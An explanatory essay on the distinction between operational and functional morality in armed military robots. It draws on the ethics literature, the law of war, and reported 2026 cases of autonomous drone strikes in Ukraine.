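# Operational and Functional Morality in Military Robots

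## Armed robots and the rules they would have to follow

A military robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result. Some of these machines carry guns or missiles, and as engineers hand more of the targeting to software, someone has to decide how that software will treat people the weapon could hit. One approach is operational morality, in which designers foresee the situations a robot will meet and fix its responses in advance. The other is functional morality, in which the machine itself can assess moral considerations and respond to them. The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen drew this distinction in the 2000s for computer systems of all kinds, and *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy, applied it to armed robots.

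In one of that study's future scenarios, Lin and colleagues describe an armed ground vehicle outside a house where insurgents are sheltering. A human supervisor orders it to fire a missile, but the vehicle's analysis indicates that the civilians inside, including women and children, greatly outnumber the insurgents. The scenario raises the question of whether the robot would be able to disobey.

To refuse an order to fire on a house with children inside, an armed robot needs an estimate of who is in the house and a rule or way of weighing that turns the estimate into a reason not to fire. A vehicle with excellent sensors but no rule about civilians would count the children accurately and still fire. The designers must also have allowed that reason to override a human order, which is a decision about authority that they have to make however good the sensors are.

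A crude version of this could be purely operational. A line of code would block the missile whenever estimated civilians outnumber estimated combatants by a ratio a lawyer chose beforehand. Much of the dispute is over whether such a simple rule would be good enough.

### Levels of human control

How much has to be built into an armed robot depends first on how much a person still does. Under remote control, a person decides on each shot, even if software handles much of the rest. The Predator aircraft of 2008 could fly itself to GPS coordinates, but an operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to fire its missiles.

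Under human supervision, the software can start an engagement while a person watches and can stop it. This does little good if the person doesn't have enough time to intervene. Lin and colleagues ask how long a supervisor would need to override a robot's decision to fire, and they doubt that human thinking can keep up with fast aircraft.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US military both use nearly this wording, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The Red Cross adds a consequence that matters for everything later: the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. (Philosophers since Kant have also used "autonomy" for choosing one's own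 ends. A gun turret has none of that, however its makers wire it.)

Military writers often describe the three arrangements as having a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. None of these is an agreed legal class, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes, and how much control a person has depends on the weapon's design, its deployment and whether an operator can step in before it fires. The same machine can move between levels. For example, Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, so that either a soldier or the robot can fire it.

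Strictly autonomous weapons are also older than the debate about drones. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun mounted on ships, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, evaluates the threat and fires. It needs very little morality of any kind, because an incoming missile has no civilians aboard and, in 2008 at least, the Navy used the fully automatic mode only as a last line of defence. The US Army's land version in Iraq was a harder case because it stood near civilian buildings, where fragments of a destroyed rocket could fall on people.

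### From sensor data to action

Most robots of the time ran on what Lin and colleagues call a three-level architecture. The lowest level is reactive, meaning that a particular sensor reading produces a particular response almost instantly, like a reflex. Some early mobile robots had only this level. Around 1950, the physiologist W. Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises" that used a photocell to seek out light, with no planning between the stimulus and the movement.

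At the top sits the deliberative layer, which holds the slower functions such as planning, learning, navigation and dealing with humans. The supervisory layer lies between the two. It translates plans into commands that the lower level can execute, and it oversees the reflexes. (This "supervisor" is software and has nothing to do with the human who gave the order at the house.)

At the house, the software starts with sensor fusion. It assigns each sensor a degree of credibility, then combines sound, images, ground movement and heat readings into an estimate of how many people are inside. It adds reconnaissance, perhaps from an aircraft overhead, and calculates a probability for the number of combatants. Other software must then check that estimate against the law and the mission's orders before any command to fire reaches the weapon. Lin and colleagues state that the software cannot be certain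 at this point, so the decision to kill will rest on a probabilistic calculation.

One weakness of the estimate is that heat sensors can count people but can't tell insurgents from civilians. The machine has to infer who is who from other signs, or somebody has to supply that information. Speed is another problem, because a gun that must hit a missile within seconds has to rely on its fast, reflex-like responses, which leaves little time to deliberate about who is standing nearby.

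### The law of war and rules of engagement

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, governs how parties may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Much of it is set out in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts its core targeting duties as binding custom, and three of those duties are directly relevant to armed robots.

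- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action gain a protection of their own.
- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The law gives no number for "excessive".
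- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

These rules complicate the case of the house. Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and killing three riflemen brings a different advantage from destroying a headquarters, so the attack is not unlawful just because civilians outnumber insurgents. The line of code with the fixed ratio would therefore apply a rule related to the legal one but different from it. The duty to cancel, however, gives a refusal some legal basis. The supervisor may have given the order before the vehicle's sensors detected the children. If the machine has the newest information, it must either act on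 that information or get it to a person in time.

Distinction can look easy in some settings. Lin and colleagues explain that the Korean sentry gun does not need to separate friend from foe because the army presumes that anyone entering the demilitarized zone is an enemy. This presumption simplifies the engineers' task, but it would endanger a defector walking south.

Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when, where and how its forces may use force in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what it forbids. For example, a commander might forbid missile strikes on any inhabited house. Since the rules change from one mission to the next, a robot would need them in a form that soldiers can update.

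Lin and colleagues found the military an attractive starting point because it had such written rules. Engineers build well to a clear specification, which general moral behaviour lacks, whereas armies already have codes that a programmer might adapt. Lin and colleagues also recognised that the strictly correct reading of a law in a specific situation is open to dispute.

### Where the question came from

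Wallach and Allen did not start from weapons, and Wallach's 2009 article *The Challenge of Moral Machines* lists lethal weapons alongside driverless trains, robot nurses, power grids and financial networks. He argues that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a suitable response, but a system likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate needs some way to evaluate its options explicitly. Otherwise, he thinks, people would have to stop extending autonomous systems into an ever wider range of activities, including weapons. He allows that robots may lack consciousness, free will or whatever else true moral decision-making requires, but holds that the practical need would remain.

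Lin, Bekey and Abney pursued this line of research at California Polytechnic State University, and they credit many of their discussions of programming morality to Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*. They completed the study, which the Office of Naval Research paid for, in December 2008. By then, Congress had set targets for a third of operational deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

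The study's sponsor was also a customer for these machines, which is worth remembering when reading it. Lin and colleagues say openly that they want to guide research on military robots rather than hinder it, and to prevent a public backlash. They still ask whether the law of war allows autonomous fighting systems at all.

At the same time, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was designing software for the US Army that would check a lethal action against encoded constraints before the weapon fired. Lin and his co-authors meant to complement his project by addressing the mostly non-technical questions. They also adopted his standard that a robot must behave better than human soldiers do, particularly by committing fewer war crimes, but need not be ethically infallible.

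### Armed autonomy in late 2026

In 2008 Lin and colleagues could write that no fielded system had full autonomy in a wide context. The war in Ukraine has since led to more autonomous weapons, though the evidence is uneven and some of the most dramatic claims have the weakest support.

Much of the AI in drones used in the war in Ukraine controls only the final seconds of an attack. An operator finds and designates a target, then software takes over and holds the lock after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and Hindustan Times reports that both armies use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the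 controls. The ministry maintains that a human decides whether to use the technology.

The best-documented case of a drone selecting its own target happened on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators launched a small fixed-wing drone, along with about five others, towards a petrol station 14 km from the front, but did not designate a target there. The drone's software then selected one, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people who were sheltering, killing three civilians.

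This account comes from a New York Times investigation of 24 August, which drew on physical evidence. According to Hindustan Times's summary of the findings, the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Two of them contained an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Nvidia identified the module as its Jetson Orin and that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

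So the forensic work comes from one side of the war. Other reports, such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), rely on the same investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. Even so, a missing antenna and readable code are much better evidence than an unsupported claim.

In *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons expert McAuliffe calls the Zaporizhzhia strike partially autonomous because humans picked the general area. Under the Red Cross definition, the weapon still counts as autonomous because nobody chose the specific object it would attack.

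The claim that autonomous drones have killed soldiers is older and much less well supported. It became public in June 2026 through New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), which attributed it to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He described a test near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten drones, set to destroy anything in a given area, supposedly killed at least two Russian soldiers. The drones also destroyed a lorry, according to Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, a report for the Swiss site Watson. McAuliffe questions whether the drones were autonomous, because if their operators had pre-programmed them, as some reports suggest, they may not have selected their targets at all. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the deaths as established,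 but the public evidence for them is only a manufacturer's claim.

Two further cases fall somewhere in between. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says his country has used a drone that selects its own targets during strikes in Crimea, though the drone is not in mass production. McAuliffe writes that Ukrainian analysts who examined Russia's V2U drones found an Nvidia computer running AI software and, in variants from late 2025, no external communications hardware. An operator could not have controlled those variants in flight, but the missing hardware does not show what the software did on its own.

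The United States says it has not gone this far. A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, while a Pentagon official insisted that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine describes future systems, but preparations are under way. The Air Force has received its first two uncrewed jets meant to fly beside piloted fighters, and it calls them semi-autonomous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reported in December on its timetable.

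None of the Ukrainian cases involves a machine like the one outside the house. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the AI in today's drones as a system that compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. Even the match can be wrong. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, says that automatic target recognition still produces a significant number of errors. The Hindustan Times account of the Zaporizhzhia code mentions terrain images and a target to attack, but no check for people nearby.

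## Operational and functional morality defined

Both definitions grew out of ordinary engineering safety. Lin and colleagues point out that the military already expects its equipment to work reliably and its weapons to destroy only designated targets. A remotely controlled vehicle can meet that standard without any moral capacity because its operator makes the choices. When a robot has to choose between courses of action, either people must have decided the right choice beforehand or the robot must be able to work it out.

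### Operational morality

Some robots work in such a narrow setting that their designers can list every option the robot will face and program a suitable response to each. Lin and colleagues call these robots operationally moral. Their actions are "completely in the hands of" their designers and the people who choose to deploy them. These robots cannot explicitly evaluate the consequences of their actions, determine which rules apply in a particular situation, or rank conflicting rules, and presumably they don't need to.

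A guard robot at the gate of an ammunition depot might run a program that a lawyer could read in a few minutes. If a person crosses a yellow line, the robot sounds an alarm. If the person then crosses a red line, the robot fires, unless the person's hands are up, in which case it calls a guard.

This robot never estimates what its bullets will do, so a fuel truck behind the intruder makes no difference to its behaviour. It also never works out whether the rule about surrender applies, because the designers chose raised hands as the sign of surrender and the robot only checks for that. When an intruder gives up, the order to shoot intruders conflicts with the duty to spare people who surrender, but the designers already resolved that conflict by writing "unless" into the rule.

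Suppose a wounded man crawls over the red line. He can't raise his hands, the program has no entry for him, and the robot shoots. Its behaviour was entirely predictable, but it was not operationally moral in this case, because the term covers only fixed responses that turn out to be acceptable. Wallach writes in *The Conscience Of The Machine* that a machine is operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict all the situations it will encounter. In a later talk that the Carnegie Council published, he called the settings where this works closed contexts, and said that operational morality was basically what existing systems had.

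A robot that follows rules may have more than operational morality, depending on how engineers put the rules in. The depot robot contains a test for raised hands, which its designers derived from the rule about surrender. A different robot might contain the rule itself and have to work out from posture, a dropped rifle and shouted words whether a particular person is surrendering. That robot would be determining whether a rule applies, which an operationally moral robot cannot do. Lin and colleagues do not specify which approach they mean when they suggest that early military robots, confined to tasks such as patrolling a border, will need only "the suitable basic, relevant rules".

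### Functional morality

Lin and colleagues describe a functionally moral machine as having "the capacity for assessing and responding to moral considerations". Wallach describes the same capacity as processing an array of moral considerations when selecting a course of action. The two sets of definitions match closely, but Lin and colleagues drew on Wallach and Allen, so the match does not independently confirm either set.

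For functional morality, a machine must estimate some morally relevant fact, such as the number of civilians within the blast radius, and that estimate must be able to change what the machine does. An armed vehicle that counts the children in a house and fires regardless of the count has assessed a moral consideration without responding to it. A gun that shuts down when its barrel overheats may spare lives, but it is responding to temperature, which isn't a moral consideration.

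In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argue that an autonomous system has to take possible harms into account when it selects its actions if it is to minimise harm. A system that causes harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but people still need protection from it. They call the driverless trains of their time "ethically oblivious" and ask whether a train should take account of five railway workers on one track and a child on the other.

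They also put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. They aim to engineer a system that acts as if it were a moral agent, and the word "functional" likewise leaves that question open. Misselhorn, in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, extends the idea to autonomous weapons, arguing that artificial systems can be functional moral agents even though they lack full moral agency.

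Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, object to calling machines "moral". People already control dangerous machines with safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, without calling those machines moral. They think machine ethicists should either explain what makes their machines moral and not just safe, or stop using the word.

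The objection seems mostly right about operational morality. The depot robot's check for raised hands is a safety feature, and little is lost by calling it one. Wallach describes moral decision-making as a natural extension of engineering safety, according to the magazine Yale Scientific. The objection is weaker against functional morality in weapons. If safety were the only goal, a missile would never launch, so a robot that weighs expected civilian deaths against the value of a target is doing more than keeping people safe. Unlike a guard on a blade, it has to judge some deaths excessive and others acceptable.

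### Assessing an action and correcting conduct

Discussions of functional morality often conflate requiring a machine to assess an action before taking it with requiring it to correct its conduct after something has gone wrong. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book, has language that supports both readings. In one passage, moral agents "monitor and regulate their behavior" in light of the harms they may cause and the duties they may neglect, which suggests continuous self-supervision. In another, the engineering task is to build machines that can assess the effects of their actions on sentient beings and use those assessments to make appropriate decisions, which a machine could do without ever learning from a mistake.

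Two hypothetical drones illustrate each ability alone. The first estimates civilian deaths before every strike and cancels any strike above a limit, but its estimate leaves out people who are indoors. It will repeat that error on every sortie until an engineer changes the software. The second makes no estimate before it fires. It compares images from before and after each strike, then fires less readily in districts where the images show dead civilians. It improves with use, but this does not help the people it hits first.

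Correction also depends on evidence that the machine may not have. If a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it will record a successful attack on a troop carrier, and someone else has to identify the mistake. Calling off an attack already under way because children have just come into view is still assessment in advance rather than correction, because the harm has not happened yet. The assessment is just made later and with better information.

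Lin and colleagues' definition of functional morality includes assessing and responding but not learning. A robot that checks every shot but never improves would therefore meet it. Requiring self-correction as well gives a stronger kind of functional morality.

### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen describe machines along two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific explains autonomy as what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity as the range of inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has enough autonomy to turn on a furnace.

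The thermostat is a slightly awkward example, because room temperature rarely matters morally. It does matter if the room belongs to a frail person in winter, but the thermostat behaves the same way in an empty warehouse. Ethical sensitivity therefore requires more than good sensors, and a machine has it only insofar as it can detect morally relevant facts and take them into account.

Machines that are low on both dimensions have operational morality. As both rise, designers can no longer fix every response in advance, and the machines move into functional morality. Full moral agency requires being high on both dimensions. It is the standing of a normal adult, who understands moral reasons and can be blamed for ignoring them.

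Engineers can also change a machine's autonomy or its sensitivity without changing the other. If they allowed a remotely piloted aircraft to release its missiles without the pilot's approval, they would increase its autonomy but not its sensitivity. If they instead installed software that recognises children and marks them on the pilot's screen, the aircraft would become more sensitive but no more autonomous.

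Existing civilian machines show the same split. An autopilot has a great deal of autonomy but hardly any ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, an advisory program for medical ethics, processes morally relevant facts about a patient but has almost no power to act. Wallach and Allen count both as cases of functional morality. They use the term loosely, since an autopilot holding its altitude isn't assessing any moral consideration. The definition fits MedEthEx much better.

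Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it, a difference that the two dimensions can hide. Their example is Corti, an AI system that analyzes emergency calls for patterns of breathing and speech that go with a heart attack. It passes its findings to the operator, who makes the decision. Lives depend on the call, but nobody has given Corti a moral role. The software that marks children on a pilot's screen would also have no moral role as long as the pilot decides whether to fire.

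Sensitivity is also hard to build. Wallach raises a difficulty, which Yale Scientific reports as the "frames problem", of how a system determines that it is in a morally significant situation, which information bears on the decision, and whether it has enough. A heat camera on the depot robot would detect the crawling man, but the robot would still need some way of treating his slow movement and his position on the ground as evidence that he is wounded and no longer a threat.

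Wallach and Allen treat independence from direct human oversight as crucial, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this emphasis can lead people to neglect other ways of controlling powerful machines. One alternative is to keep people out of the machine's path. A lift is in effect a robot train, but it never has to choose whom to run over because its shaft keeps people off the track. An army could similarly put a fence around a depot where robots operate. The other main alternative is human intervention. A robot's job should determine how much autonomy it gets, and it may have enough to do that job well without having enough to count as an artificial moral agent.

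It is also unclear whether more autonomy and sensitivity would ever produce full moral agency. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) distinguishes machines that can follow moral principles from machines that can understand them, and at the time he considered even the first kind a remote prospect. If understanding is something other than responding to more facts with more freedom, more autonomy and sensitivity will not produce it.

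### Moor's four kinds of ethical robot

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, offered a finer classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The first kind is the ethical impact agent, a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races are an example because they reduce the demand for child jockeys. A digital watch also qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.

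Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground is too close, and cash machines check that an account has enough money before paying out. Moor calls these designed reflexes. He also allows for implicit unethical agents, such as a computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam.

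An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and decide what to do. When its principles conflict, it can find a reasonable resolution. Moor says such a machine acts from ethics as well as according to it. Full ethical agents can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Moor's main example is normal adult humans.

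Moor's implicit agents correspond roughly to operational morality, his explicit agents to functional morality, and his full ethical agents to full moral agency. But an explicit agent has to handle varied situations and resolve conflicts, which the definition of functional morality doesn't require. A robot that only estimated civilian casualties and held fire when the estimate exceeded a set number would have a little functional morality, but it would be a poor explicit agent.

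Moor's category of impact agents has no counterpart in the other scheme, and it is useful for classifying weapons. Every weapon affects people's lives, but many have no ethical considerations built into them. Calling these weapons impact agents avoids suggesting that anyone gave them a morality. Impact agents are easily confused with implicit agents, though. In his Carnegie Council talk, Wallach used the camel jockeys to illustrate implicit agents, whereas Moor had used them to illustrate impact agents.

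Moor recommends explicit agents as the target for robot ethics. He considers full agency too ambitious for now, and thinks settling for implicit agents would mean being "content with too little". He cites armed drones and battlefield robots operating around civilians as a reason to take the subject seriously.

### Murphy and Woods on the people behind the robot

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, used the two terms differently in 2009. They started from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Murphy and Woods observed that these laws depend on functional morality, since the robot needs enough perception and reasoning to make moral decisions. They thought Asimov had neglected operational morality.

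Murphy and Woods used "operational morality" to mean the links between what a robot does and the decisions, assumptions and investments of the people who invent, build, commission, deploy and handle it. For Lin and his co-authors, a robot moves beyond operational morality when its setting becomes too complex for fixed responses, but the links Murphy and Woods describe remain however autonomous the robot becomes, because people still chose to build it and send it out.

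Murphy and Woods's replacement for Asimov's First Law applies to humans, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. This requires recorders that show what a robot was doing when something went wrong, checklists for emergencies, and built-in responses such as stopping when the GPS signal fails. Murphy and Woods did not accept that designers are excused when nobody could have predicted an accident. Designers may be unable to foresee a particular disturbance, but they can prepare for disturbances in general because they can be almost certain that some will occur.

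The website of Murphy's book *Robotics Through Science Fiction* departs further from the definition used by Lin and his co-authors. It applies functional morality to ethically sensitive uses such as warfare, medical decision aids and autopilots, where it says the ethical requirement is often just that the machine work correctly. A missile-defence gun with entirely fixed responses could count as functionally moral in this sense, but not under the definition in the Navy study.

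Murphy and Woods have a good point about people, but accepting it doesn't require giving up the narrower definitions. The Navy study's terms describe how a robot arrives at an action. One can use them and still ask who built, tested and deployed the robot, which affects who is to blame when it kills the wrong person.

### Five machines near the line

An anti-personnel landmine has about the simplest program a weapon can have, which is to explode when there is enough pressure on its plate. Lin and colleagues would not call it a robot, because their definition requires thinking "in a deliberative, non-mechanical sense". It is still a useful test, because people fixed its only response in advance and nobody orders each explosion.

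That does not make the mine operationally moral. It responds the same way to a child's foot and a soldier's boot, so any protection for civilians has to come from where soldiers lay the mines, whether they mark and fence the field, and whether anyone clears it after the war. A mine's fixed response might be tolerable in a strip sealed off from civilians, but the same mine next to a village path kills farmers. Operational morality is therefore a property of a machine in a particular use, so an engineer can't certify it by inspecting the device alone. In Moor's scheme, the mine is an ethical impact agent with no ethics built in.

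A ship's automatic anti-missile gun, such as the Phalanx, is far more sophisticated. It evaluates each threat before firing, but this isn't functional morality, because calculating whether an object will hit the ship involves no moral consideration. The gun is acceptable because of its designers' criteria, the crew's decision to switch on the automatic mode, and the open sea around it. A faster computer and a better radar would improve the gun without increasing its ethical sensitivity. On land near civilian buildings, as in Iraq, the same gun endangers people whom the original designers never had to consider.

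The Korean border sentry aims at people, which raises the question of who is a lawful target. The army settles this in advance by presuming that anyone in the demilitarized zone is hostile, so a person's location replaces the distinction between soldiers and civilians. If the presumption were always true, the gun could be operationally moral without being able to tell people apart. But the presumption is false for a defector, and the gun cannot detect this.

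If engineers programmed the sentry to hold fire when someone kneels with empty hands, it would become more ethically sensitive, because it would detect a morally relevant fact and act on it. It would still have a fixed response to a case its designers foresaw, so a machine can gain some ethical sensitivity and remain within operational morality.

A drone that avoids the red cross emblem is a closer case. Its software searches each camera image for the emblem, which marks medical staff, vehicles and buildings, and abandons the attack if it finds it. Someone could fairly say that this drone meets the definition of functional morality because it detects a moral consideration and responds to it.

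The three missing capacities show more clearly than the definition alone that the drone is operationally moral at best, and an implicit agent in Moor's terms. It doesn't evaluate consequences, so it will attack an unmarked truck even if the blast will destroy an ambulance just outside the camera's view. It can't determine whether the rule applies when mud covers the emblem or when fighters are shooting from behind it. It also can't rank the emblem rule against another rule. Its designers decided that the emblem matters and how the drone should respond to it, so the drone only has to recognize it.

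A more capable drone could treat the emblem as one piece of evidence among several. It might infer from stretchers and bandages that an unmarked tent is a field hospital, estimate how much a strike on the truck beside it would harm the hospital, and wait for the truck to drive away. That drone would be assessing moral considerations, even if crudely.

A learned target classifier is different because nobody specifies its response to any particular scene. Engineers collect thousands of images, label each one as showing a tank or not, and let a training procedure adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The network then scores each new image for how likely it is to show a tank. If it is connected to a weapon that attacks whenever the score exceeds 0.9, the weapon may attack something the engineers did not anticipate, such as a tractor.

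This machine isn't operationally moral, because its designers did not foresee the situations it would face and choose its responses. It isn't functionally moral either, because it only computes a resemblance to tanks, and a school bus beside the tank matters only if it changes the score. In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) call autonomous systems "ethically blind" when their decisions involve no explicit moral reasoning, and this description fits the classifier. Operational and functional morality therefore don't cover every machine.

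Whether a program is operational depends on whether its designers foresaw the situations outside the machine, and these designers never considered the tractor. They did fix a response, which was to attack at any score above 0.9. But every program fixes what the machine does in each of its internal states, so by that standard every program would be operational.

Unpredictability alone does not make a machine dangerous or give it any kind of morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Its designers may not know which move it will make next, but this raises no moral problem because the moves affect only the game. A commander could try to restrict the classifier similarly by using it only over an area that is certain to contain only enemy tanks. The restriction would then make its behaviour acceptable, however the network arrived at its scores.

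A machine that learns can still be sensitive to morally relevant facts. Moor mentions neural networks as one possible route to an explicit ethical agent, and engineers could train a network to detect civilians as well as tanks. The tank classifier is insensitive to such facts because of what its makers trained it to detect and what they connected to its output.

### The objection that everything is programming

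The functionally moral robot also runs a program. Its designers wrote the procedure that assesses each case, chose the facts it uses and set the weight of each fact. They may therefore seem to control its conduct as much as the depot robot's, which would leave no distinction between operational and functional morality.

But writing a response to each case is different from writing a procedure for assessing cases. Someone had to put each of the 144 answers into a printed multiplication table that goes up to 12 times 12. A pocket calculator uses a method instead, so it can multiply 4,817 by 693 and display 3,338,181 by following its program exactly, even if no programmer ever thought of that problem. Similarly, a chess program can find moves that would never have occurred to the people who wrote it.

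In the example of the insurgents' house, the operational version was the line of code that set a fixed ratio of civilians to combatants. A functional version would estimate the likely deaths from each available weapon, compare them with the value of the target, check whether waiting would reduce the harm, and then choose an option. Even with a complete description of this procedure, its designers could not predict what the robot would do at the next house without running the procedure on the facts there.

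This changes how people can check the robot. A lawyer can read a short list of fixed responses and object to a particular line. With a procedure, reading the code isn't enough, because people need to know how the robot will respond in cases that nobody has written down. Lin and colleagues say that whatever code of ethics a designer adopts, people will have to evaluate the system through testing and criteria from outside it.

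The objection is right that the robot did not choose its own standards. If the designers give too little weight to civilian lives, the robot will apply that weight even in situations they never imagined. It has no autonomy in Kant's sense, which requires a will that gives itself its own law, but functional morality as defined doesn't require such autonomy. Whether running such a procedure amounts to moral judgement is a separate question.

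Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that ethics can't be programmed because no algorithm gives the right answer in every situation. Moor grants the premise for the sake of argument, but replies that people act ethically without such an algorithm, and he sees no reason why a robot couldn't use a procedure equivalent to theirs. Computers often find acceptable answers in fields where no method guarantees the best one. His reply shows that the lack of a perfect algorithm is no obstacle in principle, but he doesn't supply the equivalent procedure, and nobody has fully described how a good officer decides.

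### A difference of kind or of degree

In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach says machines are operationally moral "to the extent that" designers can predict what the machines will encounter, which implies that operational morality comes in degrees. But in the same passage, he says machines will need functional morality once they cross a threshold where engineers can no longer predict their behaviour.

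The depot robot shows how a gradual change can lead to something that looks like a threshold. Suppose it checks ten yes-or-no facts about an intruder, such as whether the person is armed, running or wearing a uniform. These facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and a patient team of engineers could choose a response to each one. Twenty facts have 1,048,576 combinations, too many to go through by hand, so the engineers will write a procedure that combines the facts to determine the response. At some point, then, the engineers are choosing how the robot arrives at its responses instead of choosing each response themselves, though no particular number of facts marks the change.

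Robots therefore differ by degree in how much they may do without a person, how many morally relevant facts they can use, and how many of the situations they face someone foresaw. The contrast is usually sharper for a single decision, because either a person fixed the response to that type of case or the machine worked it out from the considerations present. One robot can do both. Its designers might forbid it from ever firing on a marked hospital but let it weigh the expected harm everywhere else, which would make its morality operational in the first case and functional in the second.

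A robot can have some of the capacities of functional morality, which operational robots lack, without having all of them. A robot with Asimov's laws would have to determine which law applies and estimate consequences to work out whether an order would harm someone. It would not have to work out how to rank the laws, because Asimov fixed their order.

We can't always tell from a robot's behaviour which kind of morality it has. If engineers filled in all 1,024 responses by copying the outputs of a good assessment procedure, the table and the procedure would behave identically in every test that used only those ten facts. They could differ once a new fact mattered. At the depot gate, a procedure that could recognise a wound and give weight to helplessness might spare the man crawling over the red line. The table could not take his wound into account because it would have no column for wounds.

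## Why complex battlefields are said to require functional morality

The robot at the depot gate shot the wounded man because nobody had anticipated his case. Its engineers could add a rule for people who crawl, but advocates of functional morality argue that a real battlefield will keep producing cases that no existing rule covers. Lin and colleagues give three factors that make operational morality insufficient for many robots: the robots' growing autonomy, influences that their designers could not anticipate, and the engineers' inability to predict how a complex machine will respond to new inputs.

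When a person approves every shot, that person decides what to do about an unusual case, such as a crawling man. As autonomy grows, software has to handle more of these cases without a person checking its decisions.

Unanticipated influences can come from a complex setting, or from people using a machine somewhere it wasn't meant to be used, as the US Army did when it took the Navy's anti-missile gun to Iraq.

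An engineer could know exactly what situations a robot will face and still not know what it will do. Lin and colleagues point out that teams now write programs with millions of lines, that no one member knows a whole program, and that its parts may interact in ways nobody has tested.

Wallach's threshold for when machines will need functional morality depends only on this last factor. But if nobody can predict what a machine will do, one might equally conclude that it should not be armed.

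### The argument step by step

Lin and his co-authors do not set out their reasoning as premises, but one can rebuild it as follows.

1. Armed robots will choose more and more of their own actions, with no person directing each one.
2. In an open setting, such as a town with people living in it, these robots will meet situations that their designers did not foresee.
3. Engineers cannot reliably predict what a complex robot will do with inputs that nobody has tested.
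4. Responses that people fixed in advance are dependable only in situations that somebody foresaw or tested.
5. So fixed responses cannot make an armed robot's behaviour dependably acceptable in an open setting.
6. Nobody should send an armed robot into a setting where nothing makes its behaviour dependably acceptable.
7. So people must either keep such robots out of open settings or give them a capacity to assess those settings and respond.

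The three factors alone don't establish that military robots need functional morality. One also has to show that armies can't or won't keep the robots out of open settings, and that a machine that assesses its situation handles unforeseen events better than one with fixed responses.

Functional morality is a fairly modest capacity. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a collection of replies by machine ethicists to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, one contributor argues that the two critics were attacking the idea of machines as full, responsible moral agents. Their criticism does not rule out "morally sensitive autonomous tools", and a robot that assesses a street before firing only needs to be such a tool.

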